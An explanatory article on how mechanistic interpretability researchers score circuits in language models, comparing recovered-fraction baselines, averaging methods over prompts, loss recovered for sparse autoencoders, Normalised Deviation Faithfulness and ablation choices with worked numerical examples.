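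| Logits after the patch (Mary, John, the) | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 4.2, 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 4.2, 1.8, 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Highest possible | No limit | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1 |
| Lowest possible | No limit | No limit | −0.02 | No limit |

Rescaling makes the four scores agree at 0 and 1, but they can differ in between. The strongest patch recovers almost all of the KL divergence but only four fifths of the logit difference. The weakest patch recovers more than a third of the KL divergence but almost none of the probability.

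The limits on recovered fraction matter when a component is harmful or a circuit overshoots. With probability as the metric, even the most harmful component would have a recovered fraction of −0.02 here, which is easy to mistake for no effect. With log-probability, a patch that raised the probability of "Mary" to 1 would have a recovered fraction of only 1.04. A claim that a head "recovers 80% of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete without the metric and the two prompts.

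### Why the fractions of separate components need not add up to 1

The recovered fractions of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are shares of a whole only under special conditions. Suppose the logit difference changes by 8 between the corrupt and clean runs, and that only three heads account for this gap, each writing directly to the output without affecting the others. Restoring them one at a time changes the logit difference by 5, 5 and −2, so their recovered fractions are 0.625, 0.625 and −0.25, which add up to 1. Restoring only the first two together gives 1.25, so a circuit that leaves out a harmful head can have a recovered fraction above 1.

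Recovered fractions can sum to more than 1 when components feed into each other. If head A passes a signal to head B and B writes it to the output, restoring either head recovers the full effect, so each has a fraction of 1 and the sum is 2. The IOI circuit contains chains like this because the S-inhibition heads direct the attention of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names and then restored the S-inhibition heads together, they recovered 1.04 of the logit difference. This fraction can't be a share of the total, because that would leave nothing for the name movers to contribute.

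An AND gate has the opposite effect, because patching either input alone recovers 0 while patching both recovers 1. Noising can also give too small a total, because backup heads compensate for a missing name mover.

Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiments on GPT-2 XL showed that the effects of patching layers separately could add up to less than the effect of patching them together. They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, either in several neighbouring layers at once or in one layer at a time, and summed the single-layer effects. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, the joint effect at its peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10 layers. Dividing all the effects by the same gap between baselines would not change these ratios.

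They suggest two explanations. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from flowing through the layers inside it, and several layers may together perform a computation that none performs alone. The extra weight that probability gives to large effects probably contributes too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across the scores, window sizes and corruptions they tried. With single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. The clear peak in a plot that uses windows is therefore stronger evidence about groups of layers than about any one layer.

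### What rescaling keeps and what it changes

With one clean value and one corrupt value for all components, rescaling divides every effect by the same number. The ranking of the components stays the same, and so do the ratios between their effects. Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule also picks out the same heads. For a search within one experiment, normalising is only a matter of presentation. (This assumes that the clean score is above the corrupt score. If it is below, dividing by the gap reverses the ranking.)

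Rescaling changes comparisons between experiments with different gaps. A gain of 2 logits is 25% of a gap from −4 to 4, but 50% of a gap from 0 to 4. Both gaps could come from the same clean prompt, corrupted in different ways. Swapping the names gives a corrupt run that prefers "John", while replacing the second "John" with a third name leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

Whether the fraction or the raw gain is the better basis for comparison depends on what the component does in the corrupt run. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference on the clean prompt by copying the right name. If the corrupt prompt swaps the names, the head would copy the other name and contribute −1, so restoring it gains 2 logits out of 8. If the corrupt prompt uses the third name instead, and the head contributes 0, restoring it gains 1 logit out of 4. The raw gain halves, but the fraction is 25%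 in both cases, which seems right because the head's function hasn't changed.

Another head might contribute 2 logits on the clean prompt and nothing in either corrupt run, perhaps because it responds only to a particular repeated name. Patching it adds 2 logits in both experiments, and its fraction doubles from 25% to 50% only because the gap is smaller. Reporting the clean and corrupt scores with the fraction lets a reader calculate the raw effect and tell these cases apart.

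The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. If the researcher normalises each prompt by its own gap before averaging, prompts with very small gaps can dominate the average, and even the ranking of components can change.

### Three baselines for a circuit

For whole circuits, researchers use several versions of the recovered fraction, which differ in what they count as zero. The simplest divides the circuit's score by the full model's:

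plain ratio = circuit / model

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for their IOI circuit is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write out this ratio and explain its values in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The ratio is zero when the circuit's logit difference is 0, so that it favors neither name. It is negative when the circuit favors the wrong name, and above 100% when the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

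Hanna and colleagues use the corrupt run as the zero point:

(circuit − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

They normalise because they compare six tasks, some scored by logit difference and others by probability difference, and these scores have different ranges.

A third version comes from a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use the score of the empty circuit, meaning the model with all its components ablated:

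(circuit − empty circuit) / (model − empty circuit)

They credit the formula to earlier work by Marks and colleagues and prefer it because both ends of the scale have a meaning. A score of 0 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model.

Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 2, the full model has 4 and the corrupt run has −4. The plain ratio is 50%, but measured from the corrupt run, the circuit recovers 6 of 8 logits, or 75%. The result for the third version depends on how the researcher ablates the model. If the replacement activations come from the corrupt prompt, ablating everything is the same as running the model on that prompt, as Hanna and colleagues point out, so the empty circuit scores −4 and the result is again 75%. If the replacement activations are averages that carry no information about the names,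 the empty circuit should score about 0, and the result is close to 50%.

This holds only if the average comes from suitable prompts. Wang and colleagues did not average over ordinary IOI sentences because that average would still contain useful information, such as the fact that one name appears twice. An empty circuit with that information might already do part of the task.

In *A Implies B*, the choice of baseline changes the impression a result gives. The paper's puzzles contain rules such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", followed by facts about A, B and D. When the question is about C, the model should begin its proof with whichever of A and B is true. The corrupt prompt asks about E instead, so the proof should begin with D. The paper identifies 13 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, in four groups, and freezes all other heads at their activations from the corrupt prompt. It reports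 plain ratios, and the last column converts them to fractions measured against the empty circuit.

| Circuit | Plain ratio | Against the empty circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 heads | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Without the heads that process the facts | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Without the heads that move the rule's information | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Without the heads that locate the rule | −0.97 | 0.02 |
| Without the heads that make the decision | −1.11 | −0.06 |
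| Empty circuit | −1.00 | 0 |

The paper concludes that removing any one group makes the remaining effect "almost trivial". The plain ratio of 0.17 for the circuit without the fact-processing heads fits that conclusion, but the same circuit recovers 59% when measured against the empty circuit. Both numbers describe a model that slightly prefers the right answer, since a model with no preference would score 0 on the plain ratio and 50% against the empty circuit. The plain ratio is the better guide to whether the circuit still solves the puzzle. The fraction measured against the empty circuit is better for showing how much of the change between the two prompts the heads account for, and it shows that the circuit without the fact-processing heads is very different from the one without the decision heads.

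For the complete circuit the two versions nearly agree, as they always do when the recovered fraction is close to 1, but they can differ widely at the levels researchers often accept. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. We can use their average scores on clean and corrupt prompts to calculate how a circuit at exactly 85% would perform on three of their tasks.

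| Task | Clean | Corrupt | Logit difference at 85% recovered | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, with a third name as the corruption | 3.80 | 0.03 | 3.23 | 85% |
| Country for a given capital | 6.12 | −6.72 | 4.19 | 69% |
| Pronoun after a stereotyped profession | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.27 | 30% |

A circuit that meets the 85% target on the pronoun task could have lost about 70% of the model's preference for the stereotyped pronoun. Such a circuit explains that preference poorly, though 85% is a fair description of how well it explains the way the model distinguishes "nurse" from "man".

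The baseline should also match the ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that uses the corrupt run as the zero point for two tests. One test replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupt prompt, so an empty circuit scores 0. The other can replace them with averages or zeros. If the clean and corrupt scores are 4 and −4 and averaging leaves the model with no preference (a score of 0), an empty circuit would score 0.5 on the second test. The library also compares each circuit with random circuits of the same size, which would help a user notice the mismatch.

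Seth and colleagues report negative scores unchanged and treat them as a sign that the circuit reversed the behaviour. But a circuit can prefer the wrong answer and still have a positive score. With the same two baselines, for example, a logit difference of −2 gives a score of 0.25. A negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong answer even more strongly than the corrupt run does. The library marks the score as invalid if the clean and corrupt values are almost equal or in the wrong order. This seems sensible, because the fraction would then be meaningless for any circuit.

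### Noise or a different word

The corruption method sets the zero point, but it also changes the state of the model that receives the patch. These two effects can be hard to separate.

The scale may partly explain why noise produced peaks two to five times as high as token replacement did in Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiments, at least for logit difference, which they always normalise. They used every pair of prompts in both directions, so if the average logit difference under token replacement is 6.85 in the clean run, it must be −6.85 in the corrupt run, a gap of 13.7. If noise left the model with no preference between the two answers, the gap would be 6.85, and the same gain in logit difference would give twice the recovered fraction. However, the peak was also higher under noise when they measured raw changes in probability, so the scale can't be the only cause.

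On the IOI task, by contrast, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered more of the logit difference when Zhang and Nanda swapped a name (1.04) than when they added noise (0.49). The gap between the clean and corrupted baselines is probably smaller under noise here too, since a swapped prompt favours the wrong name while a noised prompt only obscures the right one. If so, the two results would differ even more in raw logits than as fractions.

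The name movers' attention may explain this. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they show the same pattern with the two names exchanged, so restoring the S-inhibition heads returns their attention to the right name. Noise instead splits their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other, and restoring the S-inhibition heads does not bring back the usual pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other corrupted information still reaches the name movers. If so, the 0.49 would reflect what the S-inhibition heads can achieve in a model that noise has damaged elsewhere, more than what they do in normal operation.

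No simple correction can convert results from one corruption to the other. In GPT-J, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper on addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly matched on multiplication.

Which word the researcher corrupts also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject in IOI sentences, they missed at least two of the three name movers in all six combinations of score and corruption method. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three name movers in five of the six. The name movers copy from the first two names, and the second mention determines which name is the answer. A low recovered fraction for a name mover in the first experiment therefore doesn't mean the head is unimportant to the task.

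### Loss recovered: a baseline that is too easy to beat

A corrupt prompt is a fairly demanding zero point, because the model still processes it normally. Research on sparse autoencoders shows what can happen with a much weaker zero point. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activation vector from a few of its many learned features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than the original vector. To test whether the rebuilt vector keeps the information the model uses, researchers substitute it for the original and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

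The usual summary is the "loss recovered", which is a recovered fraction with zero ablation as its zero point:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt vector) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

On the scale used in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%.

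Setting the residual stream to zero at some layer erases everything the model has computed up to that point, including which words are in the text. The loss becomes so high that almost any reconstruction does much better. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using their own largest autoencoder as an example. It has 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations. It recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

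These figures are compatible, because they put the same loss on different scales. Suppose the loss is 2 nats (natural-log units) per token originally, 2.18 with the rebuilt vector and 12 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18 nats, compared with 10 for zeros, so it recovers 98.2%. But models improve slowly as their training compute grows, so an increase of a fraction of a nat can correspond to a large reduction in compute. The 10% figure makes the damage easier to see than 98.2% does, though it doesn't mean that the autoencoder loses 90% of GPT-4's knowledge. On the same invented scale, a reconstruction that raised the loss by a full nat, and so cut the typical probability of the correct token by 63%, would still recover 90%.

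Zero ablation has remained common. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses it to define loss recovered, but treats a good reconstruction score as necessary, not sufficient, evidence of quality. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the same formula, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an equivalent one as its main check on the model's behaviour. When two autoencoders share a model, layer and test texts, the weak baseline mainly makes both look nearly perfect and the difference between them look small, but it doesn't change which one scores higher.

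*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the zeros with the average activation over a batch of text. One reason it gives is that zeros can push the model into states it would never normally reach, which exaggerates the damage. The other is that the average is a stricter baseline. It already contains whatever is common to most tokens, so the score reflects how well the autoencoder recovers information about particular tokens. In the invented example, if the average gave a loss of 5 instead of 12, the same reconstruction would recover 94% instead of 98.2%.

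Another option is to report the added loss without rescaling it, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for nine models. With standard autoencoders, the added loss ranges from 0.080 nats per prediction for Gemma-2-9B, where the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 8%, to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B, where it falls by about 21%. If zero ablation had added 10 nats in both models, the recovered loss would have been 99.2% and 97.6%. The paper also tests a variant that removes the activations' strongest direction of variation before encoding and adds it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cuts the added loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. With the same assumed 10-nat baseline, the recovered loss would rise only from 98.8% to 99.4%.

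## Averaging the recovered fraction over prompts

Most published recovered fractions summarise hundreds or thousands of prompts. There are two common ways to combine the prompts into one number. A researcher can average the raw scores first and then compute a single fraction:

ratio of means = (mean circuit score − mean corrupt score) / (mean clean score − mean corrupt score)

Or they can compute a fraction for every prompt and average the fractions:

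mean of ratios = mean of [(circuit − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)]

The two can differ greatly. The table below gives invented logit differences for a circuit whose logit difference is 1 lower than the full model's on each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Corrupt | Clean | Circuit | Gap (clean − corrupt) | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.833 |
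| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −9 |

The circuit recovers 14.1 logits of a total gap of 18.1, so the ratio of means is 0.78. The mean of ratios is −1.64, which suggests a circuit that does far worse than the corrupt run. Prompt 4 causes almost all of this difference. Without it, the ratio of means would be 0.83 and the mean of ratios would be 0.82. If the circuit had scored 1 logit too high on prompt 4 instead of 1 logit too low, that prompt's fraction would be 11. The mean of ratios would then be 3.36, while the ratio of means would rise only to 0.89.

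The ratio of means is stable here because it weights each prompt by its gap. If f is a prompt's recovered fraction and g is its gap, the circuit recovers f × g on that prompt, so

ratio of means = sum of (f × g) / sum of g

Prompt 1 has 44% of the weight and prompt 4 has 0.6%, so prompt 4's fraction of −9 lowers the total by only 0.05. In the mean of ratios, every prompt has a weight of 25%.

The same formula shows which summary will be higher:

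ratio of means = mean of ratios + covariance(f, g) / mean gap

The ratio of means is higher than the mean of ratios when the circuit recovers a larger fraction on prompts with large gaps, and lower when it recovers a larger fraction on prompts with small gaps. The two averages agree when the fraction is unrelated to the gap.

### The IOI circuit, prompt by prompt

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for their IOI circuit is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit and calculated the percentage both this way and by averaging the percentages of individual prompts. The second method gave substantially higher results.

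Both percentages are plain ratios, so the full model's logit difference replaces the gap in the covariance formula. The circuit's percentage must therefore have tended to be higher on prompts where the full model's preference was weaker. A few outliers could produce that pattern, and on several prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference. If the circuit's logit difference is an ordinary 2 and the full model's is 0.01, the percentage is 20,000%.

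The recovered fraction also varied widely among the more typical prompts, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) as wide as 50 percentage points. For a prompt with the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, that is a spread of about 1.8 logits, almost four times the circuit's average shortfall of 0.46. Some of the variation was systematic, as the circuit recovered more when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary ... John") than when it came second.

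Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, it may match the model on average only because it overshoots on some prompts and falls far short on others. Neither way of averaging would reveal this. For example, a circuit that recovers 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, with equal gaps, scores 100% on both.

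### Small gaps and large errors

Wu and colleagues think that most of this variation is benign. They measure a circuit's "unfaithfulness" on each prompt, which is the distance of its recovered fraction from 1:

unfaithfulness = |1 − recovered fraction| = |clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupt|

The variation remained when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for every prompt, all of about the same size. It therefore doesn't arise only because researchers build circuits from edge scores averaged over many prompts, which makes a circuit suit some prompts better than others. Their main example is GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, using prompts like "The teachers from the schools", where the corrupt prompt has a singular subject. With 826 edges per circuit, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20.

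That prompt also shows how erratic a single prompt's fraction can be. Its unfaithfulness was only 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 in a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the small circuit may have matched the full model's output on this prompt by coincidence, while computing something quite different in general. To reduce this noise, they define a "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the highest value at the chosen circuit size or any larger one.

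They then compared each prompt's unfaithfulness with the size of its gap. Prompts with extremely high unfaithfulness usually had gaps close to zero, and unfaithfulness tended to fall as the gap grew. The unnormalised error, |clean − circuit|, tended to rise with the gap, so the prompts with the worst fractions were not the ones where the circuit's output was furthest from the model's.

Part of this result follows from how the score is defined. For subject–verb agreement, Wu and colleagues use a probability difference, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the error can't exceed 2 and an unfaithfulness of 80 requires a gap of 0.025 or less. Logit differences have no such limit. Wu and colleagues used them for the IOI task and report that the trends generally hold there too, as well as in Pythia-160M and at other circuit sizes. Many of the individual correlations are not statistically significant,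 which they attribute to templates where the circuits are already faithful on every prompt, leaving little variation to explain. On the greater-than task, the unnormalised error rises with the gap and then falls, so for that correlation they left out prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of gaps.

A small denominator explains why the fractions become large, but not why the error doesn't shrink in proportion to the gap. Wu and colleagues scored each edge for its contribution to the gap and found that the total score was spread over more edges when the gap was small. They infer that the most important edges contribute much more on prompts with large gaps, while the many minor edges contribute about the same on every prompt. They call this proposed mechanism selective contribution scaling. A circuit of fixed size keeps mostly the important edges, so it captures a smaller share of the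 total when the gap is small.

Here is an invented example in logits, assuming that contributions simply add:

| Gap | From edges in the circuit | From edges left out | Recovered fraction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 9 | 0.8 |

The error barely changes, but the fraction goes from 0.90 to 9. A small gap alone can't produce such an extreme fraction, because the fraction would stay between 0 and 1 if every edge contributed in the same direction. For it to reach 9, as in the last row, the edges inside and outside the circuit must nearly cancel in the full model. An extreme fraction can therefore be a sign that the circuit omits edges that work against it, although the omitted edges may have no larger an effect on that prompt than on others.

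### Does the variation matter?

The disagreement is partly about whether to judge an error against the model's behaviour on the same prompt or on the task as a whole. In the last row of the table, the circuit's error is eight times the effect it is supposed to explain, so the circuit fails as an explanation of why the model gave that particular answer. But if the aim is to describe how the model usually does the task, an error of 0.8 matters little on a prompt where the model barely responds to the change in wording.

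Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of means because prompts with small gaps affect it less. They also point out that circuit discovery methods usually average edge scores over prompts, and so select edges that explain the model's total behaviour, which the ratio of means also measures. This second argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge, a researcher could instead divide each prompt's scores by its gap during discovery, and the method would then match the mean of ratios.

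Their evidence explains the outliers that Miller and colleagues found better than it explains the wide interquartile range. GPT-2 small nearly always clearly prefers the correct name, so few IOI prompts should have a denominator near zero, and a few outliers hardly affect the interquartile range. The systematic effect of name order also suggests that the circuit really does work better on some prompts than on others. For the circuit that completes Python documentation, Miller and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer, a score with no denominator, varied widely between prompts. Some of that variation could come from the full model, whose confidence may also vary between prompts.

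Comparing the unnormalised error of Wang and colleagues' circuit with the full model's logit difference on each prompt would help settle the question. If the error were small and roughly constant, the percentages would vary mostly because of their denominators. If it were often a logit or more on prompts where the model has a clear preference, Miller and colleagues' criticism would be valid.

One weakness of the ratio of means is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Adding up the absolute errors and dividing by the total gap avoids this. The resulting error is 4/18.1, or 22%, for the four prompts in the first table, and 50% for the circuit that alternates between recovering 150% and 50%. Like the ratio of means, this measure tolerates small gaps, as Wu and colleagues want.

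### Normalised Deviation Faithfulness

Weighting by the gap doesn't help when there is only one prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, so they need a score that works on individual prompts. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The corrupt prompt keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

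The usual recovered fraction fluctuated widely on these questions as they added edges to the circuit, often going above 1 or below 0. For the astronomy questions, it was still unstable after they averaged it over all 152. They propose Normalised Deviation Faithfulness (NDF) instead, which they adapted from a benchmark's measure of the distance between circuit and model:

NDF = 1 − min(|clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupt|, 1)

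Wu and colleagues call the ratio inside the formula unfaithfulness, so NDF is 1 minus the unfaithfulness, with a minimum of 0. NDF equals the usual fraction when that fraction is between 0 and 1. If the circuit overshoots and the fraction is between 1 and 2, NDF is 2 minus the fraction, so a fraction of 1.3 gives an NDF of 0.7. Any fraction below 0 or above 2 gives an NDF of 0.

Wu and Barez illustrate this with three marketing questions. The scores are the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. (They are rounded, so the fractions don't follow from them exactly.)

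| Question | Clean | Corrupt | Circuit | Distance from clean | Usual fraction | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 1.09 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

NDF stops any one question from dominating an average, since each scores between 0 and 1. But it still divides by the gap, so small gaps distort it. The circuit is 0.14 away from the full model on question 1 and 1.09 away on question 3, where it turns a nearly certain right answer into a slight preference for the wrong ones. Both questions get an NDF of 0, because even the modest error of 0.14 on question 1 is larger than the gap of 0.12.

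On question 2, the model does better on the corrupt prompt (0.39) than on the clean one (0.17), so seeing the actual question makes it less likely to choose the right answer. The circuit scores lower than the full model, yet the usual fraction is 1.32, which would normally mean that it scores higher. Taking absolute values removes the misleading sign and gives 0.68. Clipping doesn't change this value, because the error is smaller than the gap. The 0.68 is a valid measure of how close the circuit is to the model, relative to how much the question changed the score. It doesn't mean that the circuit recovers 68% of the model's ability to answer, because seeing the question didn't improve the model's score.

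Inverted gaps also distort the ratio of means, because they give a prompt negative weight. Suppose a circuit recovers 7 of a gap of 8 on one prompt and −2 of a gap of −4 on another. The fractions are 0.875 and 0.5, but the ratio of means is (7 − 2)/(8 − 4) = 1.25. The circuit appears to recover more than the full effect, even though it recovers less than that on both prompts.

Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT library marks a fraction as invalid when the gap is almost zero or inverted. This rule would reject question 2 if applied to the three questions separately. It would keep 2.15 and −1.57 for the other two, unless the user set the threshold for a near-zero gap above 0.12. The library can also clip fractions to the range from 0 to 1, which would turn 2.15 into a perfect 1, whereas NDF gives 0.

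Declaring a fraction invalid is better when the claim is about recovering an ability, because you can't test that claim on a question that makes the model worse. NDF is better when the aim is to reproduce the model's behavior, right or wrong. A paper that excludes invalid prompts should report how many it excluded, since its result applies only to prompts where the model behaves as expected.

A useless circuit also has an average NDF above 0. In Wu and Barez's experiments on multiple-choice questions, circuits made of random edges averaged about 0.1 to 0.2. Their explanation is that the corrupt prompt still contains the answer options, so even a poor circuit sometimes ends up close to the full model. Clipping probably contributes too, because results that land near the right value by chance raise the average, while large misses count as 0 instead of negative scores.

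This matters for their main result, an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU with circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's edges). For each question, they built ten circuits, one from the original wording and nine from paraphrases, and kept the one with the highest NDF. Choosing the best of ten raises the average, but it can't explain most of the 0.6, because on the astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

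They also have some evidence that NDF is useful. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they compared the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF out of ten. They removed gender-related features found in each circuit and measured the change in bias. The bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits for the circuits with the highest NDF and 0.23 for those with the lowest. This supports using some measure of closeness to the full model, but the experiment didn't compare NDF with the usual fraction.

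### Cutoffs, medians and intervals

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) still computes a recovered fraction for each pair of prompts and averages the results. The paper studies how models predict an animate noun like "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" but an inanimate one like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". Its score is the mean logit of about 400 to 450 animate nouns minus the mean logit of a similar number of inanimate ones.

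They avoid the worst outliers by selecting the pairs first. A pair qualifies only if the clean score is positive, the corrupt score is negative and the gap is more than 0.5. An error of 1 logit then changes a pair's fraction by less than 2, compared with 10 for prompt 4 in the first table. However, the results describe only part of the data. Only 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs met the condition on the signs, depending on the model.

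The next table applies several summaries to the four invented prompts from the start of the section. The last column shows the results if the circuit scores 1 too high on prompt 4 instead of 1 too low.

| Summary | Prompt 4 too low | Prompt 4 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Mean of ratios | −1.64 | 3.36 |
| Mean of ratios, only gaps above 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Median of ratios | 0.79 | 0.85 |
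| Mean NDF | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The median describes a typical prompt well, and a single prompt with a tiny gap can't move it far. But it can hide failures on a large minority of prompts. A circuit that recovers everything on 60% of prompts and nothing on the rest has a median of 1. Reporting the quartiles along with the median would show these failures.

The spread between prompts is different from the uncertainty of the average. With thousands of prompts, a researcher can know the average precisely even though the circuit fails on many of them. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), a study of how small models detect arithmetic errors, reports that one circuit of 49 edges has an average faithfulness of 78.6% ± 7.5%. A ± figure can describe variation between prompts, variation between templates or the uncertainty of the mean, so a paper needs to specify which.

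One way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample the prompts with replacement and recalculate the fraction each time. Both the numerator and the denominator should be recalculated, since both depend on which prompts are in the resample. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses resampling to estimate how much the faithfulness of an unchanged circuit can vary by chance. It draws 2,000 pairs of resamples from test sets of 200 prompts, calculates the difference in faithfulness within each pair, and takes the 95th percentile of those differences. The median of this percentile over its experiments was 5.6 percentage points, so a difference of 3 or 4 points between two circuits tested on that many prompts could easily be noise.

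In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding figure was about 122 points. The model scored almost the same with all its components ablated as it did intact, so the denominator for the whole dataset was close to zero. Averaging the scores before dividing protects against a few prompts with tiny gaps, but not against a task where the average gap is tiny. In that case, the raw scores are more informative than any fraction.

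Miller and colleagues also encourage researchers to report worst-case performance. The lowest recovered fraction is a poor measure of it, because it often comes from the prompt with the smallest gap. The largest unnormalised error, or the 5th percentile of the fraction among prompts with a reasonable gap, is more useful. Reading the worst prompts can also show whether they share a template or a name order, as the harder IOI prompts did.

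## Scoring a whole circuit and comparing circuits of different sizes

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit depends on how they ablated the model as well as how they averaged the score. They mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit. Heads in the circuit kept their own output only at the token positions where they have a function in the circuit. They computed a separate average for each token position, using about seven sentences per template.

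Miller and colleagues repeated the test and varied these choices.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole heads | Individual connections (edges) | Substantially higher |
| Replacement value | Average over sentences | Value from one corrupt prompt | Lower |
| Token positions | Only those the circuit specifies | All positions | Lower |
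| Sentences behind each average | About seven per template | More | Higher |

Some combinations gave more than 100%, and others less than 0%. Miller and colleagues point out that if Wang and colleagues had seen such a result, they would have been much less confident in their circuit and might have included different edges.

Ablating edges at the specified positions gave the most awkward result, a median score well over 100%. This is the most literal test of Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, because they describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions. Ablating whole heads is more lenient, because it preserves every connection between the remaining heads, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that such leniency can make a circuit look better than it is. Here it had the opposite effect, so the additional connections probably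 lower the logit difference on balance.

The effects of the replacement value and the number of sentences may have the same cause. An activation from one corrupt prompt carries information about particular wrong names, which can mislead the heads that remain. An average over seven sentences carries less of it, and an average over a hundred carries very little. The score rises in that order. (The drop from using a single corrupt prompt was statistically significant when ablating heads but not when ablating edges.)

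Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a circuit test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination.

The direction of patching can affect the score even when both tests aim to measure how well the circuit reproduces the full model. One test starts from a clean run and corrupts everything outside the circuit, so information from the clean prompt can travel only through the circuit. The other starts from a corrupt run and restores the circuit's components. Clean information can then also leave the circuit and reach the output through connections outside it, so the circuit's score includes the effect of computation done elsewhere in the model.

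Two tests can score the same circuit very differently. Seth and colleagues, who built the CircuitKIT library, used six methods to find circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Three of the circuits scored a perfect 1.000 on a patching test, but 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217 when the library instead set everything outside the circuit to zero. A fourth circuit scored 0.894 on the patching test and 1.000 with zeros.

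### The ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no right choice among these tests until the researcher has decided what the circuit is supposed to do. They show this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known exactly, because the Tracr compiler produced its weights from a short program.

At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has two layers, but only the MLP in the first layer and the attention head in the second affect its output. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to that head. The only information the head uses from this edge is each character's position.

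Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. The third character has the same position code in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing that the head uses, and the edge appears unnecessary. Zeroing the value erases the position code and breaks the calculation, so under zero ablation the edge counts as part of the circuit.

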